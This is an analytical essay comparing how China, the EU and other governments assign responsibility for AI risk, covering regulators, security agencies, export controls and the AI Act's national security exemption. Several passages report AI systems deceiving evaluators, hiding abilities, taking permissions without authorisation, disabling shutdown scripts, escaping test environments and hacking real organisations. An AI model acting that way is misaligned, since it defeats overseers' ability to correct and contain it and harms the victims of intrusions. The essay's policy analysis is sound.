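The institutions also overlap. Wang (2025) signed *Accelerating the Modernization of the National Cybersecurity System and Capabilities* as a deputy director of both the CAC, a state body, and the Party commission's office. Some of the CAC's work is ordinary consumer protection. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), a report on China's revised Cybersecurity Law, describes a Beijing company's app that ran in the background and uploaded records of which other apps people installed or deleted. This is the kind of case a European data protection authority might handle, but such an authority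 does not share the CAC's other main task of keeping political criticism of the Party off the internet.

Official doctrine widens the overlap by counting political, economic, cultural, social and ecological matters as national security alongside military defence. Xi proposed this "overall national security outlook" in 2014, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set it out at length in an article for the Party's theoretical journal, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观* ("Fully implement the overall national security outlook"). The outlook now has legal force in the CAC's field through the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires cybersecurity work to follow both the Party's leadership and the outlook, according to 张's commentary on the revision, *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*. The revision also added the law's first article on AI, which supports research and calls for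 closer monitoring of risks.

Securitisation theory fits China awkwardly, because much of domestic policy there already counts as security and needs no special declaration. The label is also little help in identifying which agency is in charge, since political security is as much the job of censors as of intelligence officers. It is more useful to ask whether the Ministry of State Security or the armed forces can prevail when the CAC or the economic ministries disagree with them. Four documents from 2026 offer some evidence.

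### The CAC's safety framework

A standards committee under the CAC, known as TC260, has published a version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version covers many risks, from biased data to lost jobs, but the passages on loss of control have changed the most.

In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could lead to this, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for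 extreme situations. TC260 also advised against training on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on September 14, treats part of the danger as already present. It lists flaws in today's models, including invented answers, unreliable safeguards, taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The second behaviour closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that, in the longer term, humans may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development.

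In the new version, TC260 took one sentence of the framework's principle on loss of control almost word for word from Xi. On July 17 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and he called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by the news agency Xinhua, quotes the passage. TC260 may also have influenced Xi, since it had published its warning almost two years before the speech. The technical committee seems to have helped put the idea on the agenda, and Xi's approval then made it safer for everyone else to repeat.

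The framework's effect on developers is harder to judge. Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and companies, and that TC260 tends to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. TC260 has already done so for labelling AI-made content. Its newer working group on AI is preparing more standards, and China has begun drafting a compulsory one on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

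But the 2026 version still calls innovation and development the "first priority". Sheehan and Singer add that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that China was behind America in testing for frontier risks in 2025. The CAC would probably treat a developer whose chatbot criticised Xi more harshly than one who ignored the passages on runaway AI.

The drafting appears to have been largely civilian. The 2025 version acknowledged government-linked technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The official announcement of the 2026 version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), named only two contributors, one of them the CAC's technical centre, and referred to the rest as research institutes and companies.

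### The May 2026 policy on AI agents

On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from Geopolitechs, translates it. The policy calls for a clear division among decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. The user always keeps the right to know what the agent has decided and to overrule it.

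Controls depend on what companies use the agent for. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulator decide which uses to allow, and they can require registration, testing and product recalls. An agent that approves loans, for example, would probably have to pass official tests first. For everyday uses, such as booking restaurant tables, the policy relies mostly on companies' self-assessment and on the platforms that distribute agents.

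The policy mentions "loss of operational control" only in a list of technical risks, alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. Far more of the text promotes the use of agents. It proposes 19 fields of application, including factories, hospitals, courts and the guidance of public opinion, and supports a State Council target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. This balance is unsurprising in a document that two economic bodies signed. The Reuters report describes the policy as rules that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. That is probably too strong, because most of the translated text tells agencies and companies to study, explore or develop things, and leaves the binding details for later.

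According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think Western fears about agents assume that the agents have unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. The argument is reasonable for well-run systems, but the events of the summer weakened it. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out. Four months after the policy appeared, TC260 cited models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

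China's internet regulator and two economic bodies signed the policy, which sets out how a new kind of AI should enter the economy. Neither the Ministry of State Security nor the police signed it, though they may have commented on drafts, and the text allows unnamed "relevant authorities" to help carry it out.

### The state security minister's article

On September 13, the day before TC260 released its new framework, Chen Yixin published an article in the CAC's own magazine. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a long extract on a financial news site, gives the six risks in the minister's order:

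1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition.
2. Cyberattacks. AI finds and exploits software flaws faster and more cheaply, as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber show.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless users paste sensitive information into foreign chatbots.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries restrict chips and models in the name of national security.
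5. Strain on social governance. Algorithms amplify prejudice, nobody knows who is liable for automated decisions, and the law falls behind.
6. Warfare. Chen cites the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which AI helped to identify targets and support decisions.

None of the six is an AI that escapes human control. Chen's ministry and the CAC's standards committee therefore put quite different dangers first in the same week. Martin also points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China or mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

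According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen then called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to supervise AI security, and faster progress on laws covering AI from research to use. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* adds that he wanted this work to be under the Party's overall leadership, and wanted companies and government departments to receive regular guidance on avoiding risks.

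The article could be read as a sign of the ministry's power. Greitens (2025) finds that the ministry has become more visible under Xi, apparently because its political influence has grown, and that its tasks are central to how he governs. The CAC published Chen's article in its own magazine the day before its biggest AI announcement of the year. Some of his concerns also appear in the framework, which lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software and has a section on AI-assisted hacking.

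*中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, in the Chinese-language American newspaper 世界新聞網, calls the article Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement on AI security risks so far. This is doubtful, because Xi had spoken on the subject in July and the framework is far more detailed. The newspaper also cites the law professor Henry Gao, who told the New York Times that Chen was drawing a red line before talks with Washington and that China would not trade away political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

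But Chen writes for this magazine often. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) covered an article Chen published there the previous September, in which he complained mostly about foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry. In a still earlier article, which Liu describes in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, he already warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. His emphasis on politics is not limited to AI. In April 2026 he listed six threats to China in general and again put foreign-backed subversion first, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

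Chen's proposals also read like requests. A minister who could set up a supervision platform would be more likely to announce it than to call for it, and other bodies would have to draft and pass a new AI law. This is not conclusive, because Chinese officials sometimes use signed articles to present decisions that leaders have already made. On balance, the article suggests that the ministry can publicise its definition of the risk widely but does not write the rules. That judgement will need to change if the platform is created and Chen's ministry runs it. The CAC, a rival, would benefit from his article if it ran the platform instead.

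### The draft export controls of October 2026

Chen's fourth risk was that foreign governments restrict technology in the name of national security. Xi had made the same complaint in Shanghai, calling on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on China's own AI. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing list, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Fourteen would be banned from export, and the other 26 would need a licence.

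For large models, the proposed licence would cover the core technology, including a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its source code and its training methods. A model would come under the rule if it met any one of three tests:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By October 20 no released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
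- It has at least two trillion parameters, which is roughly a count of those weights. Four Chinese models did.
- It is in the world's top ten on overall performance, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft does not name a ranking, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives these developers a reason to release their next models before the rule becomes final. It is not yet clear whether publishing new weights would count as an export. However, exporters have had to register since October 16, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

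A strict version of the draft export rules would give the commerce ministry more control over the spread of frontier models than any state security official is known to have. The Manus case shows that an economic agency can hold security powers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the NDRC, an economic planning agency, then reversed it. Under the draft, a similar sale would also need an export licence.

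ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models and chip design as mainly about protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking tools, training data and minority languages as mainly about state security. Xi has said that strict protection of intellectual property is part of national security, so officials may not see much difference between the two aims.

### Who speaks for each government

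When China and the United States held an AI dialogue in 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry led a delegation that included the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs commission. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China's published list of participants did not include its state security ministry or armed forces.

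In 2026 China and the United States both put economic officials in charge of a new AI dialogue. Vice Premier He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, set it up and held its first session during trade talks between September 20 and 23, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. China's commerce ministry announced the result. Its spokesman described the session as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. The foreign ministry commented on the dialogue but did not lead it. Its spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

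This is weaker evidence about power inside China than it seems. Sheehan had suggested He in advance simply because Bessent was leading for the Americans and usually dealt with He. The Treasury probably led on the American side partly for convenience too, since Bessent already had a working channel to Beijing. Still, China could have insisted on the foreign ministry or sent someone from the CAC, and it seems to have been content to treat AI as part of a trade negotiation.

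The subjects for discussion fit this arrangement badly. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Before the November round in Shenzhen, he said he also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Bessent nor He runs such tests. In China the CAC does, and Sheehan thinks it would be a good partner on testing. But he notes that it focuses mostly on domestic matters and has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. Sheehan sees this as a general problem, since the Chinese officials who are used to meeting Americans often lack power, while more powerful officials often have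 no experience of such meetings or don't want them.

The channel for reporting AI incidents raises the same difficulty. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese announcement, confirmed that the two sides had agreed on the channel but did not name an agency to run it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the message would have to reach people who understand the attack, quite possibly in the Ministry of State Security, whose minister had just described American models as a serious risk to such infrastructure. If the message went to a trade official first, hours might pass before anyone could act on it.

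If Chen's article was meant as a red line, it did not stop the agreement. But talking about risks and setting up a channel required no concession on political security or data, so the agreement did not really test his influence.

### What outsiders cannot see

The largest gap concerns the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not the State Council. Sheehan's written account of who makes AI policy does not include it. In 2026 diplomats and Chen, not generals, made some of the most prominent public statements on military AI. For example, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. The army's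 news website reprinted Xinhua's commentary on Xi's speech, which shows only that it follows the leader's line.

Outsiders cannot tell whether army officers test frontier models, see the CAC's results, or can block a civilian rule that would slow a military project. Nor can they infer this from estimates of the army's spending on AI. The lack of evidence does not show that the army is weak, since it may not need to join the public process if its own commission can take a matter straight to Xi.

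The Ministry of State Security is only a little easier to observe. Sheehan reports that it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how or on which models. Like the NSA, it would have a reason to keep some of the flaws it found secret. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with such attacks.

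Outsiders sometimes learn more about Chinese models from foreign testers. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, when the model got around the limits of its test environment. The institute could test it without permission because Moonshot publishes the model's weights. If the October draft ends that practice, foreign governments will lose one of their few direct ways to learn what Chinese AI can do.

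### The five signs in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its standards committee draft most of the rules on AI, often with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry. The State Council issues the development plans, and the commerce and science ministries wrote the export draft. The Ministry of State Security does not appear as an author of any public document on general AI policy, though its minister has written a good deal of commentary.

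The CAC also has the clearest legal power, and the delayed chatbot releases of 2023 show that companies obey it. If the export controls become final, the commerce ministry will have comparable power over what leaves the country. Both agencies depend on the Party, whose leaders were able to make the NDRC the coordinator without telling the public. Krasner's argument that presidents decide which agencies have influence therefore applies even more strongly to China's leaders.

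Among the civilian bodies, the NDRC has the most influence over money, and Sheehan calls it a "super ministry" that attracts talented staff. The science ministry pays for major research projects. There is no useful public figure for how many people at the Ministry of State Security or in the army work on AI.

Chinese law gives the CAC access to domestic models, whereas American and British testers depend on companies' goodwill. The Ministry of State Security and the army presumably hold the secret information about foreign attackers.

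China's definition of AI risk combines several concerns. Political content still comes first in the binding rules, and Chen would keep it there. The economic ministries worry at least as much about falling behind the United States. Since Xi's speech in July, everyone has also had to say that AI must remain under human control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Each agency can accept that definition for its own reasons, so its success does not show which agency is strongest.

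## The European Union: a civilian regulator without power over national security

The European Commission, a civilian body that proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, leads the EU's policy on AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ that could lead AI policy instead. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it relied mainly on the EU's power over the internal market, which lets the EU replace 27 sets of national rules with one so that companies can sell the same product in every member state. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament adopted the law in 2024.

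Under that legal basis, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the risk of its model helping someone make a nerve agent, but it cannot tell a member state's intelligence service which models to use or require the service to share what it knows about people who might want a nerve agent.

### The AI Office

The AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The politician in charge is Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology.

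Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct failures and fine them only since August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or three per cent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, whereas California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation.

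Developers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks. The Commission's list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In other countries, security agencies handle much of this work.

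Experts including Yoshua Bengio drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's rules on AI models. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signatories promise to keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office checks that judgement afterwards, whereas a Chinese developer must pass a government review before launch.

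The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, extended the AI Office's powers to many of the products that developers build on their own models. For these products, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy its data, question its staff and seal its rooms. But they can only enter premises in the EU, so they could not use this power to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

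Governments were wary of giving the Commission so much power. During the negotiations they added restrictions on the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final text leaves national regulators in charge of AI in critical infrastructure and of some systems that police and border authorities provide. A national regulator must also assist whenever the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI.

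### How the security exemption grew

Article 2(3) of the Act protects the member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. It also excludes AI systems that are sold or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it makes no difference what kind of organisation is involved (the text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exemption therefore covers private contractors as well as the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

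The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems with an exclusively military purpose. National governments widened this exemption in the Council. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, proposed an early compromise. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that the justification for the compromise left basic points unclear, such as whether the Act would cover a company that built a military system without a government contract.

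France pressed hardest for the exclusion of security and defence from the AI regulation. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors. On November 18, 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the armed forces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

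The governments' joint position included the wider exemption because several member states wanted it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Agence Europe dates the decision to November 18, while European Sources Online gives December 6. Both are probably right, since ambassadors usually settle a text before ministers formally adopt it. The Parliament opposed the exemption without success. One person on its side told Maggiore and her colleagues that this was among the toughest battles of the negotiation.

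Governments had their strongest case for exempting armies. According to the Act's preamble, international law is a better framework than product rules for the use of lethal force. Exempting contractors is harder to justify. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, traces the wording on contractors to an earlier dispute. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that national security exceptions cover only what governments do themselves, and that EU law still applies when they involve private companies. The following year governments tried to put a broad exception into a proposed privacy law, and they later got almost the same words into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks the exemption arguably conflicts with the court's rulings, which would take precedence. If so, a legal challenge could narrow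 it.

### From the army to the police

Suppose a company sells an army a system that recognises faces in drone video, to spot saboteurs near a munitions depot. As long as this is its only use, neither the army nor the company has to follow the Act. Then the police borrow the system for a football final. According to the Act's preamble, even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act, and the police, as the new users, must make sure it complies.

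The Act would make that difficult to arrange for one evening. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. Police could not use the drones to look for ticket touts. To look for a murder suspect, they would need a national law that allows it, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, an entry in an EU database, and permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they could start without permission if they asked for it within 24 hours. If permission was refused, they would have to stop at once and delete all the data and results.

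If the domestic intelligence service flies the same drones over the same stadium because it fears an attack by a foreign state, the Act does not apply, even if a private contractor operates them. If the company begins to sell the system to police forces as well as armies, it must make the system comply with the Act, although the Act still does not cover the armies' use of it.

So which law applies depends on the purpose of the flight, and the government usually states that purpose. The Court of Justice distinguishes serious and specific threats to national security from the general, permanent risk of disturbances to public security. A manufacturer can't apply this distinction in advance, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply it neatly, since terrorism can fall under either heading and police and intelligence officers often work together.

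Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now use AI surveillance on climate protesters by citing national security. This is possible but not straightforward, because the Act still covers ordinary policing. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told them that the exemptions would have little practical effect, because national constitutions also protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, because oversight mostly begins after harm has occurred.

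Hungary shows that a government may not even need the exemption. In 2025 it made taking part in Pride events an offence and used facial recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* describes this as a possible breach of the Act. When civil society groups urged the Commission to hold Hungary accountable, the government had not claimed that national security was involved.

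### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Irregular, a company helping it with tests, had misconfigured an environment, so Claude could reach the real internet during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Claude got into the systems of three organisations, mostly by simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had briefed the Commission by the next day. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2.

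Virkkunen used them within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first formal requests for information. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on security, and about 20 received questions on copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies at first but later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among them, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

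The security questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. The Commission also asked whether the hacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The companies replied on November 24.

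As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, although the press has called this an investigation since October, as in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

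This is slower than the US Commerce Department's export order in June. But the Commission would have to show that a company broke a published rule, and the company could challenge a fine in court.

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts the research, testing and development of a product before a company puts it on the market or into service. Both companies were testing models when the hacks occurred, and in October several lawyers argued that this put the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

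The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as using them. The code of practice applies this requirement to a model's whole life, including before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, a company may test whatever it likes, but it must first consider what the model might do if it gets out.

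Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had examined the closely related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo interprets the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because a model that also has a commercial purpose does not have science as its "sole purpose".

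The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product development. By that comparison, running more than a thousand agents to measure the hacking skills of a commercial model looks more like product development than scientific research.

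This helps the Commission less than it might seem, because Article 2(8) separately exempts product development until the model is on the market or in service. Pistillo argues that a company can put a model into service by using it internally, but accepts that testing before that point is probably outside the Act.

Much may therefore depend on which models the agents used. If the companies were already selling those models in Europe, Article 55 probably applied. If the models were unreleased prototypes, the companies have the better argument that it did not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on sale. Location could also matter, since the rule on a company's own use of a system refers to use "in the Union".

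If the companies won, the Commission could fine a developer whose chatbot gave hackers useful advice but, strangely, not one whose agents did the hacking during a test. The exemption is still reasonable, because developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and they might test less if every experiment exposed them to a fine of three per cent of sales.

If the Act does apply, a civilian regulator is reasonably well placed to handle this kind of security problem. The main evidence is in the companies' own logs, and reading them takes technical skill more than access to secret intelligence. That skill may be harder to find, as Virkkunen told reporters that models had become so advanced that evaluating them required great expertise and enough time. The Commission would be much worse placed to judge whether a foreign intelligence service was using the same model.

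The US government may also object. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute. If the White House told a company not to answer the Commission's questions, the Commission could penalise the company but not the White House.

### How civilian rules reach the armed forces

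The AI Act does not bind armies, but it does bind many of their suppliers. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes three ways in which civilian rules affect defence. The rules influence which products companies offer, courts may interpret them in ways that restrict security agencies, and compliance can make military systems more expensive or riskier to develop. The think tank warns the agencies against relying on exemptions and urges them to join the debate on civilian rules.

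The effect on products is probably the most important. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI themselves, so they buy from companies that also have civilian customers. These companies can make a separate version for security agencies that does not comply with the Act, or sell everyone a version that does. Vogiatzoglou suspects that a separate version would often be unprofitable, in which case the exemption would matter more as a political gesture than in practice. Anthropic partly contradicts this by making Claude Gov for American national security customers, although the Pentagon is a far bigger customer than most European armies.

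The Act may still apply to a frontier model when the military product built on it is exempt, because the exemption refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. If an army builds a planning tool on a commercial model, the tool is outside the Act, but the developer must still give the Commission a risk assessment of the model it sells to other customers, and the army benefits from that assessment too.

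Standards could work in the same way. The Act requires certain civilian systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and an army would want the same qualities in most of its own software. But the detailed technical standards are late, as the EU acknowledged in the July amendment, so this influence is still mostly a prediction. EU research funding, including the defence fund, already requires recipients to obey EU law. Data protection law can also apply where the AI Act does not, for example when an intelligence service's system relies on personal data that a phone company collected.

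### The five signs in the EU

The Commission drafted the Act, but the governments rewrote the part that mattered most to their security services. The minutes that Maggiore and her colleagues obtained record positions only by country, so they do not show whether France's defence ministry, its police or its president's staff insisted on the exemption.

A regulator's legal power depends on who is using the AI and for what. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national regulators supervise most police systems. No EU regulator can apply the AI Act to an intelligence service that stays within its national security exemption.

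The July amendment entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but the ordinary budget procedure sets the amount. National armies and intelligence services are much larger than the Office, although few of their staff have anything to do with the Act.

Unlike CAISI and Britain's institute, the AI Office can demand information from developers and punish them for false answers. It has less experience than they do in examining models. The member states still hold the secret intelligence about attackers.

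The Act defines a "systemic risk" partly by its impact on the EU market, which can include harm to public health, public security or society as a whole. Virkkunen still tends to talk about AI as a product. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she suggested some companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. She also thinks today's risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that terrorists with biological weapons could be next. The Commission has taken up these security subjects, but no security agency has gained power over the developers. Within the exemption, each government largely decides for itself what counts as a threat to national security, unless the Court of Justice rules otherwise.

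## Where seven other governments put responsibility for AI risk

France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, India and Israel all have AI companies, but none has a developer that can match OpenAI or Anthropic. Their governments have to study models that mostly come from abroad. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India gave this work to a ministry for science, industry or technology. France divided it between its economy ministry and a defence secretariat under the prime minister, and Israel put most of it in the prime minister's own office.

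| Country | Body that tests or studies advanced AI | Answers to | Formal role of security agencies | National security exemption in AI law | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | INESIA, a partnership of four existing bodies | Prime minister's defence secretariat and economy ministry | Secretariat co-leads; its cybersecurity agency is a member | Yes, in the EU's AI Act | 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | Intelligence service secures government systems | Yes, for AI used solely for defence or national security | 2026 |
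| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Economy ministry, with the Cabinet Office coordinating | Defence ministry and National Security Secretariat sit on its council | None; the law has no penalties | 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Signals-intelligence agency advises on AI security | No general AI law; a lapsed bill had one | 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry and science ministry | Signals-intelligence agency advises on AI security | No general AI law; the policy on government use has one | 2026 |
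| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a research network | Electronics and IT ministry | None announced in the institute | No general AI law; the data protection law has one | 2025 |
| Israel | No single institute; national AI and cyber directorates | Prime Minister's Office | Defence ministry helps to plan national AI research | No general AI law | 2025 |

The rows for Japan, Canada, India and Israel are the oldest, and a reorganisation in 2026 could have changed them.

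### France

The first French proposals for a testing body were for a civilian authority. After Britain, the United States and Singapore announced institutes in late 2023, the think tank Institut Montaigne warned in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* that France had fallen behind. It proposed an authority to rigorously assess the most advanced models and help companies manage the risks, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024.

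The French government acted later and did less. France joined an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, before it had one of its own. InDiplomacy reported that the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, days before a global AI summit in Paris. The government gave INESIA no legal structure of its own. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), INESIA was meant to bring together existing specialist bodies. This partnership needed no new law, which probably helped because the government had no majority in the National Assembly.

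In his foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister, François Bayrou, called INESIA a first in Europe. Britain had founded its own institute more than a year earlier, so the claim could be true only of the EU.

INESIA has four members:

- ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
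- LNE, the national measurement laboratory. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years.
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine online platforms.

The economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) steer INESIA. The directorate deals with digital business and with applying the AI Act in France. The SGDSN, which includes ANSSI, coordinates security policy across ministries for the prime minister. The pairing seems to follow from INESIA's tasks, which are to study systemic risks to national security, support regulators and measure how well models work. The SGDSN already had a claim to the security work and the economy ministry to the regulatory work, so neither had to give up responsibilities to the other.

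The SGDSN is a hybrid body that belongs to the centre of government but also does security work. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, defends networks and leaves spying and hacking to the intelligence services and the armed forces, so it has less reason than the American NSA to keep a flaw secret when an AI model finds one.

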